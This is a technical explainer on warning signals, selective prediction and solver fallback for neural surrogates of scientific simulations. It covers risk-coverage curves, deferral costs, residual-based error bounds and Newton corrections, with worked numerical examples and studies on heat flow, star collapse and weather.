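# Out-of-Distribution Detection, Selective Prediction and Solver Fallback for Learned Scientific Models

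## Learned scientific models, warning signals and fallback

A learned scientific model, also called a surrogate, is a neural network that reproduces the output of a slower scientific calculation. The slower calculation is usually a numerical solver, a conventional program that solves the equations governing a problem such as airflow or heat flow. A solver typically divides space into cells and time into short steps, then works through every cell at every step. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (Tan, Rangwala and Maddix, 2026) reports that a single engineering simulation commonly takes between minutes and days. That is too slow for an engineer who needs to simulate ten thousand designs.

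To build a surrogate, researchers run the solver many times, store each input with its answer, and adjust a neural network's weights until its outputs match the stored answers. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (Gopakumar, Gray et al., 2025) lists weather forecasting, fluid dynamics and nuclear fusion among the fields that use such models. Many of these networks are neural operators, which map a whole input field, such as the initial state of a gas, to a whole solution field. The range of inputs in the stored data is called the model's training regime.

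A surrogate is faster than a solver because it performs one fixed sequence of multiplications and additions for any input, and a single pass can cover many time steps. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (Lakshmanan and Chopra, 2026) timed surrogates against textbook solvers on the same processor. The solvers' running time grew in proportion to how far ahead they computed, while the surrogates' stayed flat. At 64 steps ahead, the surrogate was 72 times faster for waves in a chemical reaction and 26 times faster for a compressible gas.

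The fixed sequence also explains why a network fails without warning. Many solvers refine a trial answer in rounds and test after each round how well it satisfies the equations. Hard cases take more rounds, and if the answer never settles, the program stops with an error. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (Thümmler and Kuroda, 2026) reports that a simulation of a collapsing star took an average of 2.3 rounds per cell when the core rebounded, and 30 in the worst cell. A network has no such test. It does the same arithmetic however hard the case is, and always returns an answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general trait of machine learning models.

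The surrogate's output also tends to look plausible, because training favours outputs that resemble the solver's fields. Lakshmanan and Chopra point to shocks, fronts and collisions as cases where a surrogate can be badly wrong and still return a plausible field. Gopakumar and colleagues note that the output may violate physical constraints while the model's reported confidence stays high.

A good test score gives limited protection, because developers usually test on cases held back from the training regime. Shikhman (2026) found in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* that accuracy on such cases does not reliably predict accuracy after a change in coefficients, boundary conditions or resolution. In Thümmler and Kuroda's star simulation, the network's R² for the change in energy fell from around 0.9 on held-back data to between 0.06 and 0.32 on a new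 run at higher resolution. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the model is no better than always predicting the average.

### Three questions a check can answer

The user of a learned scientific model needs a warning signal, which is a number that a program can compute without knowing the true answer and that should rise with the prediction's error. When the signal exceeds a threshold, the program can abstain or pass the case to the solver (fallback). Warning signals differ in what they measure, and it is easy to confuse three questions.

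A warning signal for a learned scientific model can indicate that the input is unfamiliar or that the prediction violates the governing equations or other constraints. An out-of-distribution input is unlike those of the training regime, and a detector typically measures its distance from the stored data. To check a prediction, a program can substitute it into the governing equations and compute the residual, the amount left over, which is zero for the exact solution. It can also run a feasibility check, which tests the prediction against stated constraints such as the voltage limits of a power grid. Only the solver or a measurement can directly settle whether the prediction is wrong, which is what the user cares about.

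Forecasts of record-breaking weather can be physically plausible and relatively accurate even when the weather is unlike the training data. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI weather systems with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for temperature and wind over land in 2022. It examined places and months where the weather went beyond every value recorded between 1979 and 2021. This weather was unfamiliar to the AI systems, none of which had trained on anything later than 2021. A forecast of 43 degrees where the record stood at 40 breaks no physical law. The AI systems also scored better than the physics model on heat and cold records at almost every lead time and margin, so a detector that rejected every forecast of record heat or cold would usually have discarded the better forecast.

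For wind, the AI advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. Local records are also a weak test of extrapolation, because June heat that is new to one town may be ordinary in another, and the networks trained on both. An earlier assessment by Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much. Those models each gave a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes such a forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore argue that these underestimates need not show a failure to extrapolate. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) reports a similar advantage for AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes, but does not rule out limits further from the training data.

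The star simulation shows the reverse case, in which the network's inputs were familiar and its outputs physically allowed, but the result was wrong. Thümmler and Kuroda added a gate that sent every cell with an unfamiliar state back to the solver. In one run this was 99.88 percent of cells, so the network handled only 0.12 percent. The run completed 6,000 steps without triggering the code's own checks, such as the check that waves do not travel impossibly fast. Its central density still ended 19.9 percent too low, because small errors in the same direction had added up.

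Equation checks can also miss errors, because a small residual implies a small error only where the equation does not greatly amplify the residual. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* that methods that reduce the residual are least reliable on problems where this amplification is strong.

Most studies measure a surrogate's error as its distance from the solver's answer, but a solver works on a finite grid and makes errors of its own. In *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, Patel (2026) trained identical networks on the output of different numerical schemes and examined how each network treated individual waves. Patel concludes that agreement with held-back solver data does not establish agreement with the exact equations. A residual check and a comparison with the solver can therefore disagree even when both are computed correctly.

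### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

Selective prediction means answering only the cases on which one trusts the model, and abstaining on the rest or handing them over. The idea of abstaining on doubtful cases is older than surrogates. C. K. Chow worked on it in 1957 and set out an optimum rejection rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for classification, in which a program assigns each case to one of several categories.

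If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of *c*, the expected loss from answering is the probability of being wrong, so the program should abstain when that probability exceeds *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two categories with *c* at 0.2. The program answers when the probability of the first category is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and abstains in between.

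Chow's rule assumes that the program has the true probabilities. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where an input lies between two categories, from novelty rejection, where an input is unlike anything in the data. A surrogate mostly needs novelty rejection, since the solver gives one definite answer for each input.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, introduced the terms the field now uses. Coverage is the share of cases that the program answers, and risk is the average error on those cases. They also showed that if one of the candidate classifiers is exactly right, the program can avoid all mistakes by answering only where all the candidates that fit the training data agree. But even for simple linear classifiers, there are distributions of cases on which this rule makes the program reject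 everything.

The risk-coverage curve plots risk, here the average error on the cases the program answers, against coverage, the fraction of cases it answers. Five predictions with errors of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 percent have an average error of 4 percent. Removing the prediction with the 12 percent error lowers the average to 2 percent, while removing the one with the 4 percent error instead leaves it at 4 percent. The table shows the average error as the program answers fewer cases, with one column for a signal that ranks the errors perfectly and another for a signal that swaps the two worst.

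| Share of cases answered | Average error, perfect ranking | Average error, two worst swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 4% |
| 80% | 2% | 4% |
| 60% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 1% | 1% |

With fallback, the solver handles the rejected case, and the average again covers all five cases. If the solver counts as exact, handing over the case with 12 percent error lowers the overall average to 1.6 percent, and handing over the case with 4 percent error lowers it to 3.2 percent. Handing over one case at random would also give 3.2 percent on average, so a drop in overall error after fallback is evidence for a warning signal only if it is larger than the drop expected from random choice.

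*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the approach to deep networks. Given a trained network and a confidence score, the method searches for a threshold that keeps the error on answered cases below a chosen level. The score need not be a true probability, because only how it ranks the cases matters. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed with 99.9 percent probability that the right label would be missing from the network's top five in no more than 2 percent of answered cases, while still answering almost 60 percent of all cases.

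That guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, and out-of-distribution inputs violate this assumption. Surrogates also predict quantities, while most of this literature covers models that predict categories. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) describes selective prediction of quantities as comparatively unexplored. Most existing methods apply a threshold to an uncertainty score from an already trained model.

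Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets to measure what happens when the assumption fails. Each method gave a range that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. They then applied the methods to conditions outside the training data, such as concrete older than any tested specimen. The ranges from the 11 methods that always answer contained the true value only 40 to 75 percent of the time on average. The remaining method abstained on 85 percent of cases, and on the concrete data its ranges still contained the true value for only 67 percent of the few cases it answered.

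### Scoring a warning signal

Studies of warning signals often report two summary numbers, AUROC and rank correlation. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher warning signal than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 1 means that every bad case ranks above every good case, and 0.5 is chance. Rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of cases by warning signal matches their ranking by true error. It is 1 when the two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and -1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

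AUROC depends on the error threshold that separates good predictions from bad ones. For the earlier signal that swaps the two worst of the five predictions, a threshold of 3 percent gives an AUROC of 1, because both bad cases rank above all three good ones. A threshold of 10 percent gives an AUROC of 0.75, because the one bad case outranks three of the four others. The rank correlation needs no threshold and is about 0.87.

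In the star simulation, Thümmler and Kuroda's familiarity gate had an AUROC of 0.996 for large errors, which crash the run within a few steps. For errors thirty times smaller, the AUROC was 0.66. These small errors were the ones that accumulated into drift, which was the more important failure.

Neither summary accounts for how the user will use the prediction. Tan and colleagues studied decisions about a limit, such as whether the drag on a car body is acceptable. Their program computes a range around the predicted value and calls the simulator if the range includes the limit. An error far from the limit does no harm because it doesn't change the decision. On a dataset of flow through porous material, the width of the method's ranges had a rank correlation of -0.31 with the true error. Wider ranges therefore tended to go with smaller errors, which made the width misleading as a general warning.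 The method still called the simulator slightly less often than one with ranges of constant width, in 12.7 percent of cases compared with 14.8 percent.

### What fallback costs

The deferral rate is the share of cases that the program hands over. If the warning signal depends on the prediction, as a residual does, every case first pays for the surrogate and for the signal, and the deferred cases then pay for the solver as well:

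average time = surrogate time + signal time + deferral rate × solver time

If a surrogate takes 1 second per case, a solver takes 100 seconds, and the warning signal takes almost no time to compute, then deferring 10 percent of cases to the solver gives an average of 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 seconds per case. This is about 9 times faster than running the solver on every case, compared with 100 times faster for the surrogate alone.

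Once the surrogate is fast, the speed-up depends almost entirely on the deferral rate. At a deferral rate of 10 percent, the speed-up can't exceed 10, however fast the surrogate is. Cutting the surrogate's time to a tenth of a second would raise the speed-up only from 9.1 to 9.9, whereas halving the deferral rate to 5 percent would raise it to almost 17. Lakshmanan and Chopra's measurements fit this pattern. They deferred a quarter of their cases, which limits the speed-up to 4, and achieved a speed-up of about 3 with surrogates that were 26 and 72 times faster than the solver when used alone. Average error fell by 43 to 52 percent, compared with the roughly 25 percent expected from deferring a random quarter of cases.

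Computing the warning signal can also take a long time. If the gate uses only the input, the network can be skipped on deferred cases. Thümmler and Kuroda calculated that, with this arrangement, fallback saves time only if the deferral rate is below (1 − *g* − *r*) / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the network's runtime and *g* the gate's, both as fractions of the solver's. Their network took 0.17 times as long as a solver call and their gate 0.39 times as long, so the deferral rate had to be below 53 percent. The gate deferred about 97 percent of cells, and the calculation took 136 percent of its original time.

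A faster, approximate gate would have moved the break-even point to 98 percent, about the same as the existing deferral rate. Better networks did not help much either. Two networks had deferral rates of 98.1 and 99.7 percent of cells, even though one lasted four times as long as the other before crashing. Small errors had carried the simulation so far from the training data that nearly every cell was unfamiliar.

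The solver's share of the total running time also limits the speedup. In this code, the calculation that the network replaced took at most about 17 percent of the running time in the phase after the core's rebound. Even a perfect surrogate that took no time to run would have made the simulation only about 1.2 times faster.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Deferral rates are often high because failures are rare. Suppose 1 percent of predictions are bad, and an alarm catches 90 percent of them while also going off for 10 percent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 predictions:

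| | Bad predictions | Good predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are real, or about 8 percent, even though the alarm has an AUROC of 0.90 as a yes-or-no signal, which most readers would consider good. Good predictions outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

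The alarm is still useful because it reduces the share of bad predictions among those it lets through from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. A false alarm that triggers fallback takes extra time but does not harm accuracy, because the solver recomputes a case that was already fine. With the running times above, the average is 11.8 seconds per case. When failures are rare, most of the time that could still be saved comes from reducing false alarms. If the alarm flagged 1 percent of good predictions instead of 10 percent and still caught 90 percent of bad ones, the average would fall to 2.9 seconds and the speed-up would rise from about 8 to about 35.

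Tan and colleagues report figures close to this calculation. On the porous-flow data, the surrogate alone put 1.8 percent of cases on the wrong side of the limit. The rule with constant-width ranges, which were calibrated on held-back cases to contain the true value 90 percent of the time, sent 14.8 percent of cases to the simulator. It caught 98 percent of the wrong decisions, but only 12 percent of the simulator calls were necessary. Across their six datasets, 12 to 31 percent of the calls were necessary.

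Their own method narrows the ranges near the limit, where a narrower range is most likely to avoid a simulator call. On a dataset of chip layouts, it cut simulator calls from 46.4 percent of cases to 11.6 percent. Most of that reduction came from the surrogate becoming more accurate during the same training. When the team froze the network and changed only the ranges, calls fell only to 43.0 percent.

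## When a small residual means a small error, and when it does not

A residual takes little compute, so it is an obvious trigger for fallback when the user knows the governing equations. How well it works depends on the equation, because the ratio of residual size to error size varies from equation to equation and, within most equations, from one kind of error to another.

### Linear problems

Many simulations require solving a linear problem, *Au* = *f*. The list *f* holds known numbers, such as heat sources, *u* holds the unknowns, such as temperatures, and the matrix *A* encodes the equation. Suppose a surrogate returns *û* instead of *u*. Its error is *e* = *û* − *u* and its residual is *r* = *Aû* − *f*. Since *f* = *Au*, the residual is *r* = *Aû* − *Au* = *Ae*. Multiplying the residual by the inverse of *A* therefore gives the error, *e* = *A*⁻¹*r*.

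Let ‖*v*‖ be the size of a list *v*, the square root of the sum of its squares, and let ‖*A*‖ be the largest factor by which *A* can enlarge a list. Then ‖*r*‖ is at most ‖*A*‖ × ‖*e*‖, and ‖*e*‖ is at most ‖*A*⁻¹‖ × ‖*r*‖. Together these give a bound on both sides:

‖*r*‖ / ‖*A*‖ ≤ ‖*e*‖ ≤ ‖*A*⁻¹‖ × ‖*r*‖

A user needs the stability constant, ‖*A*⁻¹‖, to turn a residual into a guarantee about the error. The upper end of the error range is the lower end multiplied by the condition number, ‖*A*‖ × ‖*A*⁻¹‖. A problem with a large condition number is ill-conditioned.

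A system with two unknowns is enough to show the difficulty. Let *A* be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.001, and let the true solution be (1, 1), so *f* is (1, 0.001). The stability constant is 1,000.

| Prediction | Residual | Error | Errors the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 to 1 |
| (1.01, 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 10 |

The prediction (1, 2) is off by 100 percent in one of its two numbers, yet its residual is a tenth of that of (1.01, 1), which is nearly right. A fallback threshold between the two residuals would accept the bad prediction and send the good one to the solver. The bound guarantees that the prediction with the larger residual is the worse one only when the ratio of the larger residual to the smaller exceeds the condition number, which is 1,000 here.

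Jiang and colleagues prove that for any linear problem and any size of residual, there is a wrong answer with a residual of that size whose error reaches the upper end of the bound. They construct it by moving away from the true solution in the direction that *A* shrinks most, which in the example is the second coordinate. For nonlinear equations, the same construction reaches half that error if the residual is small enough.

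This is a worst case, and a given surrogate may not come near it. If all of a network's errors pointed in the same direction, the residual would be proportional to the error and would rank the cases perfectly by error size, even with a condition number of 1,000. The ranking becomes less reliable when the mix of directions in the error varies from case to case.

The size of the residual also depends on how the equations are written. Multiplying the second equation in the example by 1,000, as a change of units might do, leaves the solution unchanged but raises the residual of (1, 2) to 1. The residual of (1.01, 1) stays at 0.01, so the point with the larger error now has the larger residual. For equations about fields, measuring the residual in a different way is the equivalent of this rescaling.

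### Broad errors and fine ripples

The equation −*u*″ = *f* on the interval from 0 to 1, with *u* fixed at zero at both ends, describes the steady temperature of a heated bar with cold ends. If the prediction is wrong by *a* sin(*kπx*), a wave with *k* half-waves along the bar, differentiating twice gives a residual of (*kπ*)² × *a* sin(*kπx*). For a fixed amplitude *a*, the residual therefore grows with the square of *k*.

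A broad error with *k* = 1 and a height of 0.1 leaves a residual of height 0.99, while a ripple with *k* = 32 and a height of only 0.001 leaves a residual of height 10.1. The ripple is a hundred times smaller than the broad error, but its residual is about ten times larger. If both errors were present, the ripple would almost completely hide the broad error in the residual.

The stability constant of this equation is 1/π², or about 0.10, so a small residual guarantees a small error. A large residual, however, can come with a small error, because the ratio of residual to error has no upper limit. On a grid, the ratio is at most about 4 divided by the square of the spacing. With 128 points this maximum is about 64,500, compared with a ratio of 9.9 for the broadest error, and halving the spacing quadruples the maximum.

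Measurements by Jiang and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a Fourier neural operator, a common type of neural operator that works on the wave content of a field, on the two-dimensional Poisson equation with a 128 × 128 grid. When they tested it on a 256 × 256 grid, its error rose only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent. Its mean squared residual rose from 698 to 15,100, so the root-mean-square residual grew by a factor of 4.7. A residual threshold chosen on the coarser grid would be useless on the finer one.

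Near a resonance, a large-scale error leaves an even smaller residual. The equation *u*″ + *κ*²*u* = *f*, a one-dimensional Helmholtz equation, describes a string driven at a steady frequency. With fixed ends, a broad error of height *a* leaves a residual of height |*κ*² − π²| × *a*. The factor |*κ*² − π²| falls from 9.87 at *κ* = 0 to 0.87 at *κ* = 3 and 0.26 at *κ* = 3.1. At *κ* = 3.1, an error of height 0.1 leaves a residual of only 0.026, and the stability constant is almost 3.9, up from 0.10 at *κ* = 0.

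### Measuring the residual in the dual norm

For the heated bar, the dual norm of the residual gives the error without any unknown constant. For any test function *v* that is zero at both ends, we can divide the integral of *r* × *v* by ‖*v*′‖, the size of the slope of *v*. The dual norm is the largest value this ratio can take.

Because *r* is −*e*″, integration by parts turns the integral of *r* × *v* into the integral of *e*′ × *v*′. This integral is at most ‖*e*′‖ × ‖*v*′‖, with equality when *v* is the error *e*. The dual norm therefore equals ‖*e*′‖, the size of the error's slope, which is the energy error for this equation.

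The dual norm divides the residual at wave number *k* by *kπ*. The broad error above now scores 0.31 and the ripple 0.10, which ranks them correctly. The energy error still weights the ripple more heavily than a user interested only in temperature would want. Removing that extra weight requires dividing by *kπ* again, which amounts to solving the equation.

*A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban, 2025) gives the general form for partial differential equations (PDEs), in which the error lies between two constants times the dual norm of the residual. For heat flow in a material whose conductivity varies from place to place, the constants are 1 over the largest conductivity and 1 over the smallest. If the conductivity ranges from 3 to 12, the dual norm determines the energy error to within a factor of 4,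 on any grid. If it ranges from 1 to 50, the factor is 50. The paper contrasts this norm with the ordinary mean squared residual, which in general does not control the energy error.

The check requires an extra solve, because finding the best test function means solving an equation. For the heated bar, the best test function is the error, so the check takes as much computation as the answer. The method is worthwhile when the original problem is harder than the one behind the norm. For example, when the conductivity varies, the norm requires only a problem with constant conductivity. Ernst and colleagues reduce the computation further for complicated shapes by doing the extra calculation on a simple region that encloses the real one, which gives the upper bound, and on a simple region inside it, which gives the lower bound.

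Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, go further for Poisson's equation by restricting the network. Their model multiplies each wave component of the input by a learned factor, where the exact solution would multiply it by 1/*λ*, with *λ* the known value that the equation assigns to that wave. The squared energy error is then a sum over waves:

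squared energy error = sum of *λ* × (1/*λ* − learned factor)² × (strength of that wave in the input)²

The sum separates the network's mistakes from the input's content. An unfamiliar input increases the error when it puts weight on waves where the learned factor is poor. Dong and Cheng tested a score based on the sum under four conditions, including inputs with waves from outside the training range, and it consistently predicted the energy error. An average of the network's mistakes over all waves could mislead, because it ignores which waves the input contains. The sum is exact only when 1/*λ* is known in advance, and most equations that need a surrogate have no such formula.

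### Boundary conditions and other constraints

A differential equation usually has many solutions, and the boundary conditions select one of them. For *u*″ = 0 with *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, the solution is *u* = *x*. The prediction *x* + 5 is wrong by 5 everywhere, yet its second derivative is zero, so its residual inside the interval is exactly zero. Only a check at the ends reveals the error. A complete bound for this equation needs both parts:

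largest error ≤ largest boundary error + 1/8 × largest interior residual

Initial conditions play the same role in time-dependent problems, and many systems have further side conditions, such as conservation of mass or a fixed relation between two predicted fields. Much of the evidence on such conditions comes from physics-informed neural networks, each of which represents a single solution as a function of position and time. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the equation's residual at sampled points, so it may need no solver data.

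Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, tested what happens when a side condition is only a penalty in the training objective. One test problem was Poisson's equation, written so that a flux *q* must balance the heat sources and must also equal the gradient of the temperature *u*. If a network predicts *q* and *u* separately, *q* can balance the sources perfectly while *u* is badly wrong. Musah trained matched pairs of networks. In each pair, one network had the relation between *q* and *u* built in, and the other had a weak penalty for breaking it.

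In 53 of 64 pairs, the penalised network had the lower residual but violated the relation by more than the tolerance, while its partner satisfied every condition. This happened in 72 percent of pairs for Poisson's equation and 94 percent for a fluid equation. In these 53 pairs, the partner's residual was typically about 34 times larger, so anyone choosing by residual would have confidently picked the network that violated the relation. These counts do not measure distance from the true solution.

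Musah's remedy is to compare residuals only among candidates that satisfy the side relation, the boundary conditions and an integral that must vanish for any valid flow. These checks can also miss errors. Musah built a network with a bias towards four vortices at chosen places, and it passed every check. It still passed after Musah removed the source term that drives the flow, and the total strength of its vortices fell only from 0.601 to 0.569.

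### Certified bounds for physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network can also have a large error despite a residual close to zero at every training point. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) reports such a network, whose temperature field was far from the exact solution. A network trained on solution data alone came closer.

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of a small residual with a large error. The equation is *u*(*x*) = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, checked at evenly spaced points. A function can be zero at each of these points and climb to 1 almost immediately after each one. With ten gaps between the points, a slope of about 1,000 is enough for the function to equal 1 over 98 percent of the interval. The training error is exactly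 zero, and adding more points does not help if the slopes grow as well.

The remedy is to limit how sharply the candidate functions can vary. The mathematical condition is compactness, and capping every candidate's slope and fixing its value at one point is one way to ensure it. If the slope can't exceed 5 and the points are 0.1 apart, a function that is zero at all of them can't rise above 0.25 in between. For equations with a unique solution, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that approximations whose residuals shrink to zero converge to the true solution if and only if they stay within a compact set.

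Convergence alone does not give an error for a particular network. For that, Mukherjee and colleagues assume a stability constant, and their bound becomes that constant times the sum of two terms, the largest residual at the checked points and an allowance for variation between them. The allowance disappears if a program can prove a limit on the residual over the whole region. They used formal verification software to do this and compared the resulting bounds with the measured errors:

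| Equation | Certified bound | Measured error | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 45 minutes |
| Wave | 0.00047 | 0.00025 | 37 minutes |
| Allen–Cahn (phase separation) | 0.041 | 0.022 | 50 minutes |
| Linear elasticity | 0.0155 | 0.0106 | 83 minutes |

The bounds are tight, at 1.5 to 2.2 times the measured errors. The Poisson bound is the certified residual, 0.0321, multiplied by the stability constant of one eighth, plus a tiny boundary error. The bounds were much looser for the Van der Pol oscillator, an equation with a parameter that makes it stiffer, meaning that fast and slow changes occur together. As Mukherjee and colleagues raised the parameter from 1 to 5, the measured error grew from 0.0003 to 0.0012, while the larger of the two certified bounds grew from 0.017 to 0.23, or from 54 to 190 times the error.

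These certificates are too slow to serve as a fallback trigger. Certifying one network's answer to a two-dimensional Poisson problem took 45 minutes, while Jiang and colleagues' solver took 0.04 seconds to solve such a problem on a 128 × 128 grid. The solver's answer comes without a proof, but a user who wants to check thousands of cases will choose the solver. Mukherjee and colleagues list an extension to neural operators as an open problem.

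Hillebrecht and Unger (2025), in *Prediction error certification for PINNs*, treat linear equations that run forward in time, and build on a bound from *Certified machine learning* (2022). That bound adds up three contributions at time *t*:

error ≤ *M*e^(*ωt*) × initial error + integral over *s* from 0 to *t* of *M*e^(*ω*(*t* − *s*)) × residual at time *s* + boundary term

The numbers *M* and *ω* describe how fast the equation can make a disturbance grow. If *ω* is negative, as for heat escaping from a bar with cold ends, the equation damps old errors; if it is positive, they can grow exponentially. The three terms account separately for a wrong initial condition, a violated equation and a wrong boundary condition, which a single training score would combine.

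The boundary term made the bound hard to use in practice. It required a growth function that mathematicians can derive for textbook cases but not for complicated shapes, and it applied only to equations that damp disturbances. Hillebrecht and Unger replaced it with terms that use the boundary error and its rate of change over time. They estimate the remaining constants from numerical approximations of the equation, without solving the original problem. The bound agreed closely with the true error for the heat equation and stayed above it for slow viscous flow around a cylinder. Because the constants are estimated numerically, a computed bound is only as rigorous as those estimates.

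Nonlinear systems have bounds of this kind as well. *Mathematical Modeling of Cancer-Bacterial Therapy* (2026) proves that, for a system of five coupled equations, the squared error is at most a constant times the combined residual of the equations, the initial conditions and the boundary conditions. The constant depends on the length of the simulation but not on the network. Proving that such a constant exists is enough to justify training on the residual, but a fallback rule needs the constant's value.

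### Nonlinear equations and the Newton step

For a nonlinear equation, the factor between residual and error changes with the solution, but a program can estimate the error by treating the equation as linear near the prediction. Write the equation as *R*(*u*) = 0, and let *R*′(*û*) be its derivative at the prediction. The program solves the linear problem

*R*′(*û*) × *d* = −*R*(*û*)

for the correction *d*, which estimates the true solution minus the prediction. This is one step of Newton's method, which many solvers repeat until the answer settles.

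Suppose the equation is *u*² = 4, the wanted solution is 2 and the surrogate returns 2.1. The residual is 0.41 and the derivative is 4.2, so the estimated correction is −0.0976, while the true correction is −0.1. If the surrogate instead returns 0.1, the residual is −3.99 and the derivative is 0.2, so the estimated correction is almost 20, while the true correction is 1.9.

*Residual-Based Error Corrector Operator to Enhance Accuracy and Reliability* (Jha, 2023) gives conditions under which the error left after correcting a neural operator's prediction is proportional to the square of the original error. The derivative must be invertible at the prediction, the second derivative must stay bounded between the prediction and the solution, and the original error must be small enough. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (Singh, Cao and colleagues,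 2026) gives the factor as *γL*/2, where *γ* bounds the inverse of the derivative and *L* bounds how fast the derivative changes. For the prediction 2.1, this factor times the squared error is 0.0024, exactly the gap between −0.0976 and −0.1.

The error is unknown, so a program cannot check directly that it is small enough. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem, which Jha uses, gives conditions that a program can check from the prediction alone. The program looks for a radius *r* around the prediction such that the Newton step is no longer than *r*/2 and the derivative changes slowly enough within *r*. If it finds one, exactly one solution lies within that radius. For the prediction 2.1, any radius from 0.2 to 2.1 qualifies, so a solution must lie within 0.2 of the prediction. For the prediction 0.1, no radius qualifies, and the program could then call the solver.

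Jha tested the correction on a reaction-diffusion equation, which describes a substance or heat that spreads while reacting. The correction made neural operators almost a hundred times more accurate. This helped most when an optimisation program searched for the best design, because such searches tend to leave the training regime. The correction kept errors in the resulting designs below 7 percent, compared with up to 80 percent for the neural operator alone.

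The check requires one linear solve per case. For a linear problem, that solve already gives the full answer. For a nonlinear one, the saving depends on how many rounds the solver would otherwise need. In Thümmler and Kuroda's star simulation the average was 2.3, so a check equivalent to one round would take more than 40 percent of the computation of a full solve. Singh and colleagues avoid this solve at prediction time by computing Newton corrections in advance for a set of extra inputs and training a second model to predict the correction and its uncertainty. With this method, optimising the design of insulating building parts took 18 minutes instead of 178 hours. However, a new input can fall outside the second model's own training regime.

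The Newton step can also lead to the wrong solution. If the wanted solution of *u*² = 4 is 2, a prediction of −2.1 still passes the Newton–Kantorovich test, with the same figures as 2.1, because −2 is also a solution. The test proves only that some solution is near the prediction.

Shock waves are a physical example of this problem. In Burgers' equation, a simple model of a gas, the rate of change of *u* plus the slope of *u*²/2 is zero. At a shock, *u* jumps and has no slope, so mathematicians use the weak form of the equation, which requires only that the total *u* in any interval changes by the net flow through its ends.

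Suppose *u* starts at −1 to the left of the origin and +1 to the right. One solution keeps the jump at the origin forever. The flow *u*²/2 is 0.5 on both sides, so the amount of *u* in any interval stays constant and the weak form holds exactly. In the physical solution, the jump spreads into a smooth ramp, *u* = *x*/*t*, between −*t* and *t*. At time 1, the stationary jump, called an expansion shock, has a residual of zero but an average absolute error of 0.5 across the ramp.

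An additional energy check can catch it. In a real gas, friction can only remove energy at a jump. The energy *u*²/2 flows at a rate of *u*³/3, which is −1/3 on the left and +1/3 on the right, so the stationary jump creates energy at a rate of 2/3. Reversing the two sides gives a genuine shock, which also has zero residual but destroys energy at the same rate. Mathematicians call this requirement an entropy condition, and a residual check on problems with shocks is incomplete without it.

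### Experiments on ill-conditioned systems

Jiang and colleagues compared methods that differ in how they use the residual, on the same test cases. The Fourier neural operator learns only from solver data. PINO with test-time optimisation starts from a network trained on both data and residuals, then adjusts its weights for each new case over 500 or 1,000 steps to shrink the residual. PCFM builds the solution in stages and pushes the residual towards zero at each stage. The team's own method, the Error-Conditioned Neural Solver, corrects its solution several times, each time using a network that takes the residual field as input. This network is trained to reach the correct solution, not to lower the residual.

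The table shows the mean squared residual and relative error on cases from the training regime for the Helmholtz equation and for Kolmogorov flow, a turbulent flow driven by a wave-shaped force.

| Method | Helmholtz: residual | Helmholtz: error | Kolmogorov: residual | Kolmogorov: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 421 | 1.2% | 1.22 | 5.4% |
| PINO, test-time optimisation | 9.65 | 6.4% | 0.048 | 21.1% |
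| PCFM | 3.91 | 10.8% | out of memory | out of memory |
| Error-Conditioned Neural Solver | 0.39 | 0.3% | 0.25 | 0.8% |

Ranking the first three methods by residual gives the exact reverse of ranking them by error. For the Helmholtz equation, PCFM's residual is about a hundred times lower than the neural operator's, but its error is nine times higher. In the turbulent flow, test-time optimisation had the lowest residual of all the methods, but its error was 26 times that of the Error-Conditioned Neural Solver.

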